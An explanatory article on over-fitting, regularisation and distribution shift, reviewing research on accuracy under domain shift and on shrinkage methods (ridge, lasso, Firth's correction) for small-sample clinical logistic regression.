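# Generalisation under domain shift and over-fitting with little data: when regularised classifiers help and when they do not

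## Over-fitting, regularisation and distribution shift explained

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "ill" or "well" to a set of blood measurements. A learning algorithm derives the rule from labelled examples, and the rule is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also labels new inputs correctly. When there are few examples, the algorithm often over-fits, which means it learns patterns that appear in those examples only by chance. Generalisation can also fail because of distribution shift, where the inputs that the classifier meets in use come from a different population than the examples did. This is called domain shift when the change is from one recognisable setting to another, such as from one hospital to the next. Practitioners often respond to both problems with regularisation, which is anything added to training that favours some rules over others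 for reasons beyond fit to the data. But over-fitting shrinks as the sample grows, while collecting more examples from the old population does not reduce a shift, so a method that cures over-fitting may not help with the shift.

### Training, validation and test error

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the basic quantities with the example of buying mangoes at a market stall. A buyer has recorded the colour and softness of mangoes eaten earlier, and whether each was good, and wants a rule for predicting whether the next one will be good. The true risk of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a mango picked at random from the same supply. The buyer cannot compute this, but can compute the empirical error, which is the share of the recorded mangoes that the rule mislabels. The difference between the true risk and the empirical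 error is the generalisation gap. Plain training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches a class of candidate rules, such as all straight lines across the colour-softness square, for the one with the lowest empirical error. In practice the algorithm minimises a smoother quantity, usually the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

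Developers estimate the true risk by holding data back. They fit the weights on a training set, and the error on that set is the training error. They use a validation set to make choices that training does not make, such as how long to train. The option that does best on the validation set does so partly by luck, so its validation error is a little too low. An unbiased estimate requires a test set that nobody has used for any choice.

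### Thirty patients and forty measurements

Suppose a clinic has 30 patients with 40 measurements each. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "ill" if the sum is positive. It classifies every patient correctly if the sum is +1 for each ill patient and −1 for each well one. This gives 30 equations in 40 unknown weights, which have a solution for any set of diagnoses as long as no patient's measurements are an exact linear combination of the others'. Even if the diagnoses were decided by coin toss, some weights would therefore give zero training error, but they would be right only 50% of the time on new patients with coin-toss diagnoses. The chance of finding such a perfect fit falls only gradually as patients are added. With 80 patients, twice the number of measurements, a linear classifier can still perfectly fit half of all possible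 sets of diagnoses.

Neural networks do the same at a larger scale. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on the test images.

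A perfect fit is therefore compatible with useless rules and with good ones. Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of generalisation, bounds the gap by the capacity of the class of candidates, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For a class that can fit coin tosses the bound is empty. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the name benign interpolation for the fact that large networks nevertheless often predict well after fitting their data perfectly. (Double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows, belongs to the same family of surprises.)

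### Bias and variance

Regularisation trades one kind of error for another, and a single weight is enough to show the exchange. Let the weight's true value be 1, and let the sample yield an estimate that is right on average but scatters around 1 with variance v. Now shrink the estimate by multiplying it by a factor c between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error becomes

(1 − c)² + c²v.

The term (1 − c)² is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the estimates over all possible samples. The term c²v is the variance, the error that comes from the particular sample drawn. With little data, say v = 1, the unshrunk estimate has error 1, and halving it reduces the error to 0.5. With a hundred times more data, v is 0.01, the unshrunk error is 0.01, and halving the estimate raises the error to about 0.25. The best factor is 1/(1 + v), which moves towards 1 as data accumulate. A rule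 over-fits if it is shrunk too little and under-fits, missing structure in the data, if it is shrunk too much.

### The main regularisers

The commonest method adds a penalty on the weights w to the average loss over the n training examples:

L2: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; w) + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

L1: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; w) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The penalty strength λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to fit. An L2 penalty (also called ridge, or weight decay in neural networks) pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so large weights shrink most and hardly any reach zero exactly. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on large and small weights, so it sets many of them to exactly zero and in effect discards the corresponding measurements.

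The example of the 30 patients shows why some penalty is nearly essential for a small linear model. Once the weights separate the two groups, doubling all of them lowers the log loss further, because every predicted probability moves closer to 0 or 1. Without a penalty, the weights therefore grow for as long as training runs. With any positive λ, they settle at finite values.

Other regularisers leave the loss formula unchanged or change it less visibly. Early stopping halts training when validation error stops falling. Weights usually start near zero and grow during training, so this too keeps them small. Dropout sets each output of a layer to zero with a fixed probability at every training step, so the network cannot depend on particular units always being present together. Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with softer ones such as 0.95 and 0.05, so extreme probabilities no longer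 give the lowest loss. Freezing layers applies to networks already trained on an earlier, larger dataset. The developer keeps most of the weights fixed and fits only the rest to the new data, which leaves far fewer weights to estimate from a small sample.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, these methods helped less than their reputation would suggest. Weight decay raised the test accuracy of the large network from 85.75% to 86.03% and that of AlexNet, an older network, from 76.07% to 77.36%, but lowered that of a network with one hidden layer from 50.51% to 50.39%. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images helped more, raising the large network's accuracy to 89.31% without weight decay. They concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. However, they trained on tens of thousands of images, and the arithmetic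 of the single weight suggests that a penalty helps most when v is large.

### A penalty as a prior belief

The L2 penalty has a probabilistic reading, and much of the case for "Bayesian" classifiers starts from it. Before seeing the data D, suppose that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights after seeing the data:

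p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(w | D) = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + (1/2σ²) Σⱼ wⱼ² + constant.

The first sum is the log loss on the training data and the second is an L2 penalty. The weights that minimise their total are the most probable weights given the prior and the data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Dividing by n to match the earlier formula gives λ = 1/(2nσ²), so a narrower prior gives a stronger penalty, and a fixed prior has less influence as n grows. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives the L1 penalty in the same way.

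A regularised classifier of this kind is thus already probabilistic, and calling its penalty a prior does not change its predictions. It does make clear that the penalty encodes an assumption about the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about networks that interpolate their training data. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a model class to good generalisation, but no theorem does so for the small norm of an individual network's weights. Calling small weights "simple" therefore makes a substantive assumption look like a general principle of method.

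A fully Bayesian prediction differs from MAP because it keeps every setting of the weights in play, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Suppose that only two settings of a model's weights are plausible. One has posterior probability 0.6 and predicts a 95% risk for a patient; the other has probability 0.4 and predicts 30%. MAP estimation uses only the more probable setting, so it predicts 95%. Averaging over both gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%. The two methods agree when the data determine the weights and diverge when they do not, as with small samples and inputs far from the training data. For neural networks, nobody can compute the integral over all weight settings exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

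Accuracy would not reflect the difference between 95% and 69%, since both are classified as "ill", so two other measures are useful. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the event. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a calibrated model would make it underestimate risk but leave its AUROC unchanged.

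### Three kinds of shift

Everything so far assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) sort departures from that assumption by what changes. Here, x stands for the inputs and y for the label.

- Covariate shift changes p(x). A clinic trains a model on patients of working age and applies it to the very old, while any given set of measurements still carries the same risk.
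- Label shift changes p(y). An epidemic triples the share of ill patients, though the ill look as they did before.
- Concept shift changes p(y | x). A new treatment arrives, and measurements that used to precede death now precede recovery.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also count the arrival of unknown classes as concept or semantic shift, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a fox to classify.

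Gardner and colleagues describe almost all real shifts as unknown mixtures of the three types. Their benchmark, TableShift, consists of 15 yes-or-no tasks on tables of records. They measured how much accuracy a well-tuned tree-based model lost between its source (the distribution it trained on) and its target (the one it was tested on). Accuracy fell by 1.25 points when the task was predicting income in a different region, and by 34.49 points when it was predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer the next question correctly. The benchmark includes only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so these losses are not typical.

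Concept shift is the hardest case for any method that sees only source data, because those data contain no sign that the relation between x and y will change. It also seems to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 86,000 model configurations to examine natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in p(y | x) were the most prevalent kind.

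### Tuning on the source

Developers usually choose λ on a small dataset by cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They then keep the λ with the lowest average error. With little data, the chosen value can vary a good deal from sample to sample. Even a perfect choice would be the best λ for the source domain, not necessarily the target, because all five parts come from the source.

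In the single-weight example, the source favours a shrinkage factor of 0.5 at v = 1. If the right weight for the target is 0.2, the best factor is 0.1, and using 0.5 instead raises the error from 0.02 to 0.34. If the right weight for the target is 2, the best choice is no shrinkage at all. A shift can therefore make the tuned penalty too weak or too strong, and we cannot tell which from source data alone. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) call a method for unseen domains incomplete without a strategy for selecting the model.

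### Accuracy on the line

Performance on the source is often a very good guide to performance on the target. Test data from the source is called in-distribution (ID), and data from elsewhere is called out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. After a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line. ID accuracy explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The line usually lay well below the diagonal, which means that models were less accurate on OOD data, but by a predictable amount.

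Miller and colleagues' most important finding for regularisation is that, for a given type of model, changing the regularisation, stopping earlier or training on as little as 1% of the data moved models along the line but not above it.

A simple model shows why. Let the inputs of each class be a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w has accuracy Φ(w·μ / σ‖w‖), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and push the centres some way in a random direction. In high dimension a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so the push hardly matters, and

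Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

The OOD accuracy depends on the weights w only through the ID accuracy, so a penalty that changes w can move a classifier only along this line. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% should have about 87.5%.

The trend is looser in tabular data. Across the TableShift tasks, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy, and the change in the label distribution accounted for nearly all the remaining variation. The correlation pools different tasks, so it may partly reflect only that some tasks are easy both ID and OOD.

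### Where the line breaks

The derivation assumed a shift that is the same in every direction apart from the random push. If the source cloud is longer in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, the line disappears, and Miller and colleagues found that ridge regularisation then improves robustness. Experiments on images matched the theory. When they added equal noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10, ID accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in OOD accuracy, against 93% for noise with the same covariance as the images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks on wildlife camera photographs, the strength of the weight decay affected the line itself.

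Higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy sometimes goes with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. This can happen when a cue that predicts the label in the source misleads in the target, such as a background that appears with one animal in the source and a different animal in the target. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of Camelyon17 networks for one to ten epochs (passes through the data). Across epochs, ID and OOD accuracy tended to move in opposite directions. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only those retrained for ten epochs, which may explain why earlier comparisons had missed it. On two other datasets, early stopping based on ID accuracy led to a poor choice of epoch for the target.

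Over-fitting can reverse the usual positive correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had tied the label to the geographic region and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Their explanation is that memorising a wrong label requires weight on irrelevant features. Each such weight does little harm in the source domain, but the small errors add up when a shift moves many irrelevant features together. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network prevented a perfect fit, the correlation stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels. Of all the exceptions to the usual correlation, this one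 gives regularisation the clearest role under shift, but it requires both noisy labels and a misleading cue.

Researchers also dispute whether the line reflects the world or the benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets on which better ID accuracy predicts worse OOD accuracy. In a chest X-ray task, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, but they checked the subsets on models not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images showed the same reversal. The subsets varied greatly in size. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest had 250 of 3,929 images. *Are Domain Generalization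 Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests that the overall pattern arises because most benchmarks contain no harmful change in the misleading cues they are supposed to test.

### A yardstick for regularisers

Where a line exists, it separates two effects that a bare OOD score mixes up. In 2020 Taori and colleagues proposed to measure effective robustness, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes as OOD accuracy beyond what the line fitted to baseline models predicts:

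effective robustness = OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy at the model's ID accuracy.

On the earlier line with slope 0.7, a penalty might raise a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 95% ID and from 81.5% to 87.5% OOD. This reduces over-fitting and benefits users in the target domain, but the penalty's effective robustness is zero because the OOD gain is what the line predicts. If OOD accuracy had reached 90%, the penalty's effective robustness to the shift would have been 2.5 points.

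*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) cautions that high effective robustness does not guarantee a good classifier. If a heavy penalty lowers the same classifier's accuracy to 80% ID and 75% OOD, it is 2.8 points above the line, but its OOD accuracy is 6.5 points lower than before. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore adds relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. With few training examples, the interventions it compares often failed to achieve both kinds of robustness at once.

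## Logistic regression on small patient samples

Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of an event, such as dying in hospital after heart surgery. When the outcome is yes or no, the usual model is logistic regression. It multiplies each measurement, or predictor, by a coefficient, adds the results to an intercept, and treats the sum as the log-odds of the event, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the risk. Researchers often have only a few dozen or a few hundred patients to fit it on, and statisticians have long recommended penalties for such small samples. Penalties should work well in the studies below, because the small samples lead to over-fitting and the studies test each model on new patients from the same population, so there is no domain shift. The studies therefore do not test how penalties perform under shift, where the right amount of shrinkage may be different.

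### Events per variable and the calibration slope

A study of 2,000 patients of whom 20 died contains little information about what predicts death. Statisticians therefore often measure sample size in events per variable (EPV), the number of patients with the rarer of the two outcomes divided by the number of coefficients the researchers considered, including those for predictors they later dropped. Twenty deaths and ten candidate predictors, each with one coefficient, give an EPV of 2. A well-known rule of thumb is to have an EPV of at least 10, though recent work suggests that no single threshold suits every model.

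The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are too spread out or not spread out enough. To compute it, researchers apply the model to new patients and fit a second logistic regression, whose only predictor is the log-odds that the model predicted:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (predicted log-odds).

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, the usual sign of over-fitting. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average risk. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event only 75% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time. With b = 2 instead, a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to an actual risk of 69%.

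*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. The developers of one model considered 52 coefficients using data from 754 patients, 191 of whom had a malignant tumour, so the EPV was 3.7. They kept 12 predictors and applied no shrinkage. On 312 other patients the model's calibration slope was 1.09, although one would expect a slope well below 1 at such a low EPV. A standard shrinkage formula would have multiplied the coefficients by 0.89 and moved the slope further from 1, to 1.22. Only 75 of the 312 patients had a malignant tumour, so the slope is uncertain and the example proves little on its own.

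### How each method shrinks the coefficients

The baseline is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. This is the same as minimising the log loss with no penalty. In small samples, these coefficients are too far from zero on average.

Uniform shrinkage corrects them after the fit. The analyst multiplies every coefficient by the same factor S and then resets the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate. The ideal S is the calibration slope that the uncorrected model would have in the whole population. If that slope is 0.8, multiplying the coefficients by 0.8 brings it to 1. Nobody can observe the population slope, so the analyst has to estimate it from the sample. One common estimate is a heuristic formula by van Houwelingen and Le Cessie:

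S = 1 − P/LR.

Here P is the number of coefficients, and LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model without predictors. A set of P useless predictors would give an LR of about P by chance, so S is roughly the share of the apparent fit that is not due to chance. With P = 10 and LR = 40, S is 0.75.

To estimate S with the bootstrap, the analyst draws patients at random, with replacement, from the original sample to form a new sample of the same size. The analyst then fits the model to the new sample and measures its calibration slope on the original one. The average slope over a few hundred repetitions is the estimate of S.

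Ridge and lasso shrink the coefficients during fitting. Ridge adds an L2 penalty to the log loss, and lasso adds an L1 penalty, which can drop predictors from the model. Analysts first put the predictors on a common scale. They leave the intercept unpenalised and usually choose the penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation.

Firth's correction, which the statistician David Firth published in 1993 to remove most of the small-sample exaggeration, maximises

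log-likelihood + ½ log |I(β)|.

I(β) is the Fisher information matrix, and its determinant measures how precisely the data would estimate the coefficients if β were their true value. Each patient contributes to the matrix in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the patient's predicted risk. This quantity is largest when p is 50% and approaches zero as p nears 0% or 100%, so the added term penalises coefficients that push predicted risks towards those extremes. For a single group of n patients with k events, the estimated risk becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1). If none of 20 patients had the event, maximum likelihood gives a risk of 0% and Firth's correction gives 2.4%. With thousands of patients, the extra half event hardly matters. The correction has no λ to tune, but it pulls the average predicted risk towards 50%, so analysts re-estimate the intercept afterwards.

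### Sixty simulated settings

Van Calster and colleagues created 60 settings by combining five values of events per variable from 3 to 50, three sets of predictors, two levels of correlation between predictors, and event rates of 10% and 50%. For each setting, they generated a population of a million patients and drew 1,000 samples from it. They fitted every method to every sample and measured the calibration slopes on another million patients generated by the same process.

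Maximum likelihood gave the lowest median slope, and the shrinkage methods moved it closer to the ideal value of 1. Ridge with cross-validation tended to shrink too much, with median slopes above 1 at low EPV, and the bootstrap factor usually came closest to 1.

For individual samples the results were less reassuring. In most settings the slopes varied more from sample to sample with shrinkage than without it, and Firth's correction was the only method that consistently reduced the variation. To combine the average error with the scatter, Van Calster and colleagues computed the root mean squared distance (RMSD) of the log slope from its ideal, which is log 1 = 0:

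RMSD = √(mean of (log slope)²).

The logarithm makes a slope of 0.5 as bad as a slope of 2. If every slope were wrong by a factor of two, the RMSD would be 0.69. The table gives the values for five uncorrelated predictors and an event rate of 50%.

| Method | EPV 3 (30 patients) | EPV 5 (50) | EPV 10 (100) | EPV 20 (200) | EPV 50 (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
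| Uniform, heuristic formula | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Uniform, bootstrap | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ridge, cross-validation | 2.23 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Ridge, information criterion | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Lasso, cross-validation | 4.05 | 2.91 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Firth's correction | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

With 30 patients, ridge and lasso with tuned penalties did worse than maximum likelihood without a penalty, even though people recommend tuned penalties for samples this small. With 100 patients, every method did slightly better than maximum likelihood, and with 500 the differences had almost gone.

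The table makes the shrinkage methods look worse than they are in general. When lasso dropped every predictor, the slope was undefined, and Van Calster and colleagues set it to 10. This cannot explain all of the 4.05, since log 10 is only 2.3, so some slopes must have been even more extreme. Uncorrelated predictors are also unfavourable for ridge. When predictors were correlated, shrinkage generally reduced the RMSD, and ridge had the highest AUROC of all the methods. Firth's correction did not improve the AUROC, and it shrank the coefficients only slightly.

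The two ridge rows use the same penalty but differ in how the analyst chooses λ. Choosing it by the information criterion, which estimates the error on new data from a single fit to the whole sample, gave an RMSD of 1.29 at 3 EPV, compared with 2.23 for cross-validation. The comparison is imperfect because Van Calster and colleagues substituted Firth's correction whenever the information-criterion version failed to fit, but it suggests that much of the trouble comes from choosing λ rather than from the penalty itself.

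### Why samples that need the most shrinkage get the least

Strangely, across the 1,000 samples in each setting, the shrinkage a method applied usually correlated negatively with the optimal shrinkage. Hans van Houwelingen had noticed the same thing in a small simulation in 2001. Firth's correction was again the exception, and its correlation was positive in every setting.

This can happen with the heuristic formula. Suppose two research groups draw samples of the same size from the same population and fit ten coefficients each. In the first sample, chance exaggerates the effects of the predictors, so LR is 50 and the formula gives S = 0.8. In the second, chance hides part of the effects, so LR is 20 and S is 0.5. The first group should shrink its coefficients more because they are inflated, while the second group's may already be too small. LR can be large either because the predictors are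 strong or because of luck.

Cross-validation has a similar weakness, because all its folds come from the same sample. A pattern that is exaggerated in the whole sample will tend to appear in both the fitting and held-out data, so large coefficients seem to predict well and cross-validation selects a small λ.

Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, give an extreme example with two datasets that differ in one patient's outcome. Each has 100 patients and a single yes-or-no predictor, whose true coefficient is 1. In both, 9 of the 80 patients with the predictor had the event. Of the 20 without it, none had the event in the first dataset and one did in the second. Šinkovec and colleagues chose λ for ridge from between 0.000001 and 100 by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one patient at a time.

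In the first dataset, a model with no penalty predicts a risk of 0% for each of the 20 patients without the predictor, and none of them had the event. Any shrinkage raises these predictions and makes the loss worse, so cross-validation selected the smallest λ available, giving a coefficient of 13.94. In the second dataset, holding out the one patient with the event leaves 19 without it, so the unpenalised model predicts a risk of 0% for a patient who had the event. The log loss for that patient is enormous, and only heavy shrinkage reduces it. Cross-validation therefore selected the largest λ, giving a coefficient of 0.06. Firth's correction gave coefficients of 1.7 in the first dataset and 0.55 in the second.

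When Šinkovec and colleagues generated 500 datasets by the same process, cross-validation selected the smallest available λ in 42% of them and the largest in 38%. The middle half of the resulting calibration slopes ranged from 0.07 to 18.4, compared with 0.53 to 1.77 for Firth's correction.

The first dataset is an example of separation, in which one predictor or a combination of predictors perfectly identifies patients with one of the outcomes. Separation is common when events are rare. In the larger simulation by Šinkovec and colleagues, with up to 15 predictors of mixed types, it occurred in as many as 85% of the samples in one setting. They also computed the λ that an oracle with access to the true risks would have chosen. The oracle's λ also varied a good deal between samples, but the tuned λ was a poor choice because it mostly varied in the opposite direction to the oracle's.

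Their alternative is to fix λ before seeing the data. An L2 penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, so an analyst can derive λ from an assumption about plausible effect sizes. They assumed a 95% probability that raising a predictor by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of the event by between ¼ and 4. Fixing λ avoids the instability of tuning, but the penalty cannot adapt if the assumption is wrong. When predictors were strong and none were useless, ridge regression with this fixed penalty predicted the true risks better than any method except the oracle. With weaker predictors it shrank the coefficients too little, and after they added five useless predictors, cross-validated ridge generally had the smaller error.

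### What an uncertain shrinkage factor does to one prediction

The simulations describe what would happen over many samples, but a researcher has only one. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, examined how precisely one sample determines the shrinkage factor, S. Their main example is a linear regression that predicts a patient's systolic blood pressure in one year from seven predictors. With 262 patients, the bootstrap estimate of S was 0.94, and 95% of the bootstrap values lay between 0.77 and 1.18. With a random 50 of these patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the range was 0.43 to 1.21. A value above 1 means that the coefficients are too small and should be increased, so the data from 50 patients did not establish whether the coefficients should be shrunk.

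Their published equation makes it possible to follow this through for one person. It adds 0.46 mmHg to the prediction for each mmHg of current systolic pressure, 0.41 for each mmHg of diastolic pressure and 0.45 for each year of age. Take a patient who is 20 mmHg above average in systolic pressure, 10 mmHg above average in diastolic pressure, ten years older than average, and average in every other respect. The unshrunk prediction is

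0.46 × 20 + 0.41 × 10 + 0.45 × 10 = 17.8 mmHg above the average.

Uniform shrinkage multiplies this distance by S. With S estimated from 262 patients, the prediction is 16.7 mmHg above average, and it varies from 13.7 to 21.0 over the range for S. With the same coefficients but the range for S from 50 patients, it varies from 7.7 to 21.5. A doctor might well treat a patient differently at 7.7 than at 21.5. The coefficients would also change with a new sample of 50, so the full uncertainty is larger.

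Riley and colleagues made the same comparison for every participant. With 262 patients, the predictions from the two ends of the range for S differed by more than 10 mmHg for only seven people. With 50 patients, they differed by that much for ten people, and by more than 15 mmHg for three of those ten.

This uncertainty also depends on how much of the variation in the outcome the predictors explain. In another of their examples, four predictors explained 81% of the variation in children's lung capacity, and S ranged only from about 0.9 to 1.1 with as few as 20 children. However, the measure of explained variation they used cannot come close to 1 when the outcome is yes or no, so the uncertainty is usually greater in logistic regression. In their logistic simulation, with 20 predictors and between 100 and 1,000 patients, λ varied most in the smallest samples, where the calibration slopes of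 some methods ranged from about 0 to 5.

### Better tuning and better penalties

Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) argue in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* that part of the failure is avoidable, because standard ten-fold cross-validation chooses a penalty λ that is too large on average. It fits each trial model on 90% of the patients, so it finds the best λ for a sample 10% smaller than the real one, and smaller samples need more shrinkage.

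Their remedy is to enlarge the sample before cross-validation. They draw patients with replacement until they have n × 10/9 of them, so that 90% of the enlarged sample is n. They then run ordinary cross-validation, repeat both steps 100 times, and keep the λ with the lowest average loss. They tested this in a simulation with 900 patients and 12 predictors, seven of them useless, and counted a model as well calibrated if its calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. Maximum likelihood produced a well-calibrated model in 46% of samples, and ridge and lasso with the new tuning did so in about 65%. With 680 patients the figures were 35% and 53%. Resampling from the records of 16,679 heart-valve patients gave similar results.

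This small change brings a real improvement, and it shows that the earlier findings on ridge and lasso were partly due to default software settings. But about a third of the models were still poorly calibrated at 900 patients. The new tuning removes a bias towards large λ and some of the scatter, but it cannot identify samples in which chance has inflated the coefficients. Pavlou and colleagues advise against using it when there is separation. Their sample sizes were also far above the 30 or 50 patients at which Van Calster and colleagues found the worst failures.

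Another reply is to drop the assumption that all coefficients need the same penalty. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) drew 400 small training sets from a health survey of 21,570 people and predicted systolic blood pressure with linear regression. They gave one penalty to age, sex and body mass index, which earlier research had linked to blood pressure, and another to the remaining 14 predictors, five of which were random noise. With 100 people per training set, using two penalties reduced the mean squared error of prediction by 16% compared with ordinary ridge. Two-penalty ridge needed about 50 people to reach the accuracy that ordinary ridge reached with about 85 and unpenalised regression with about 135. When they assigned predictors to the two groups at random, accuracy was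 on average no worse than with a single penalty.

The advantage comes from outside knowledge about which predictors matter, which such a small sample could not have supplied. With this knowledge included, however, the 95% confidence intervals for the predictions contained the right value only 88% of the time. A Bayesian version, which puts a prior on the penalties, raised this to 95%.

Cross-validation picks the λ that predicts most accurately, which may not be the λ that gives a calibration slope of 1. A single strong penalty also shrinks the coefficients of good predictors along with those of useless ones. van de Wiel and colleagues therefore tried local shrinkage, which gives each coefficient its own penalty and uses a prior that leaves the coefficients of strong predictors mostly unshrunk. In logistic regressions on 100 simulated patients, local shrinkage was better calibrated than Firth's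 correction when predictors were weak and about as well calibrated otherwise. The fixed penalty that Šinkovec and colleagues favoured shrank coefficients too much when predictors were strong. These comparisons used only 50 training sets per setting, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

### How many patients a model needs

If no method can reliably rescue a small sample, the researcher should work out beforehand how large the sample has to be. A widely used calculation starts from the heuristic shrinkage factor. The researcher decides how much shrinkage is tolerable, usually S = 0.9, and solves for the number of patients. The Cox–Snell R², a measure of the variation that a model explains, satisfies R² = 1 − exp(−LR/n) in the development sample, so LR = −n log(1 − R²). This R² is inflated by over-fitting, and the value to expect in new patients is about S times as large.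 Substituting both into S = 1 − P/LR gives

n = P / ((S − 1) log(1 − R²/S)),

where R² is now the value that the researcher expects in new patients, for instance from earlier models of the same disease. With ten coefficients, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.2, the formula gives about 400 patients. With R² = 0.1 it gives about 850. Weak predictors thus require more patients, which a fixed rule of ten events per variable ignores.

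The formula's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the heuristic shrinkage factor. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (Pate, Martin and Riley, 2026) compared this factor with the optimal one in about 14,000 simulated settings. For models with an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.85, the heuristic factor was too high by 0.10 on average, which means too little shrinkage. For models with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.65, it was too low by 0.14. The average error of the bootstrap factor was about a third as large. The heuristic factor's bias also affects the sample sizes that the formula recommends. For models with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.9, these sample sizes gave an average slope of 0.81 instead of the intended 0.9. A calculation by simulation, which fits models to artificial data of increasing size until the average slope reaches the target,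 was accurate for both strong and weak models. Pate and colleagues stress that both calculations control only the average slope, and that the slope still varies considerably between individual samples.

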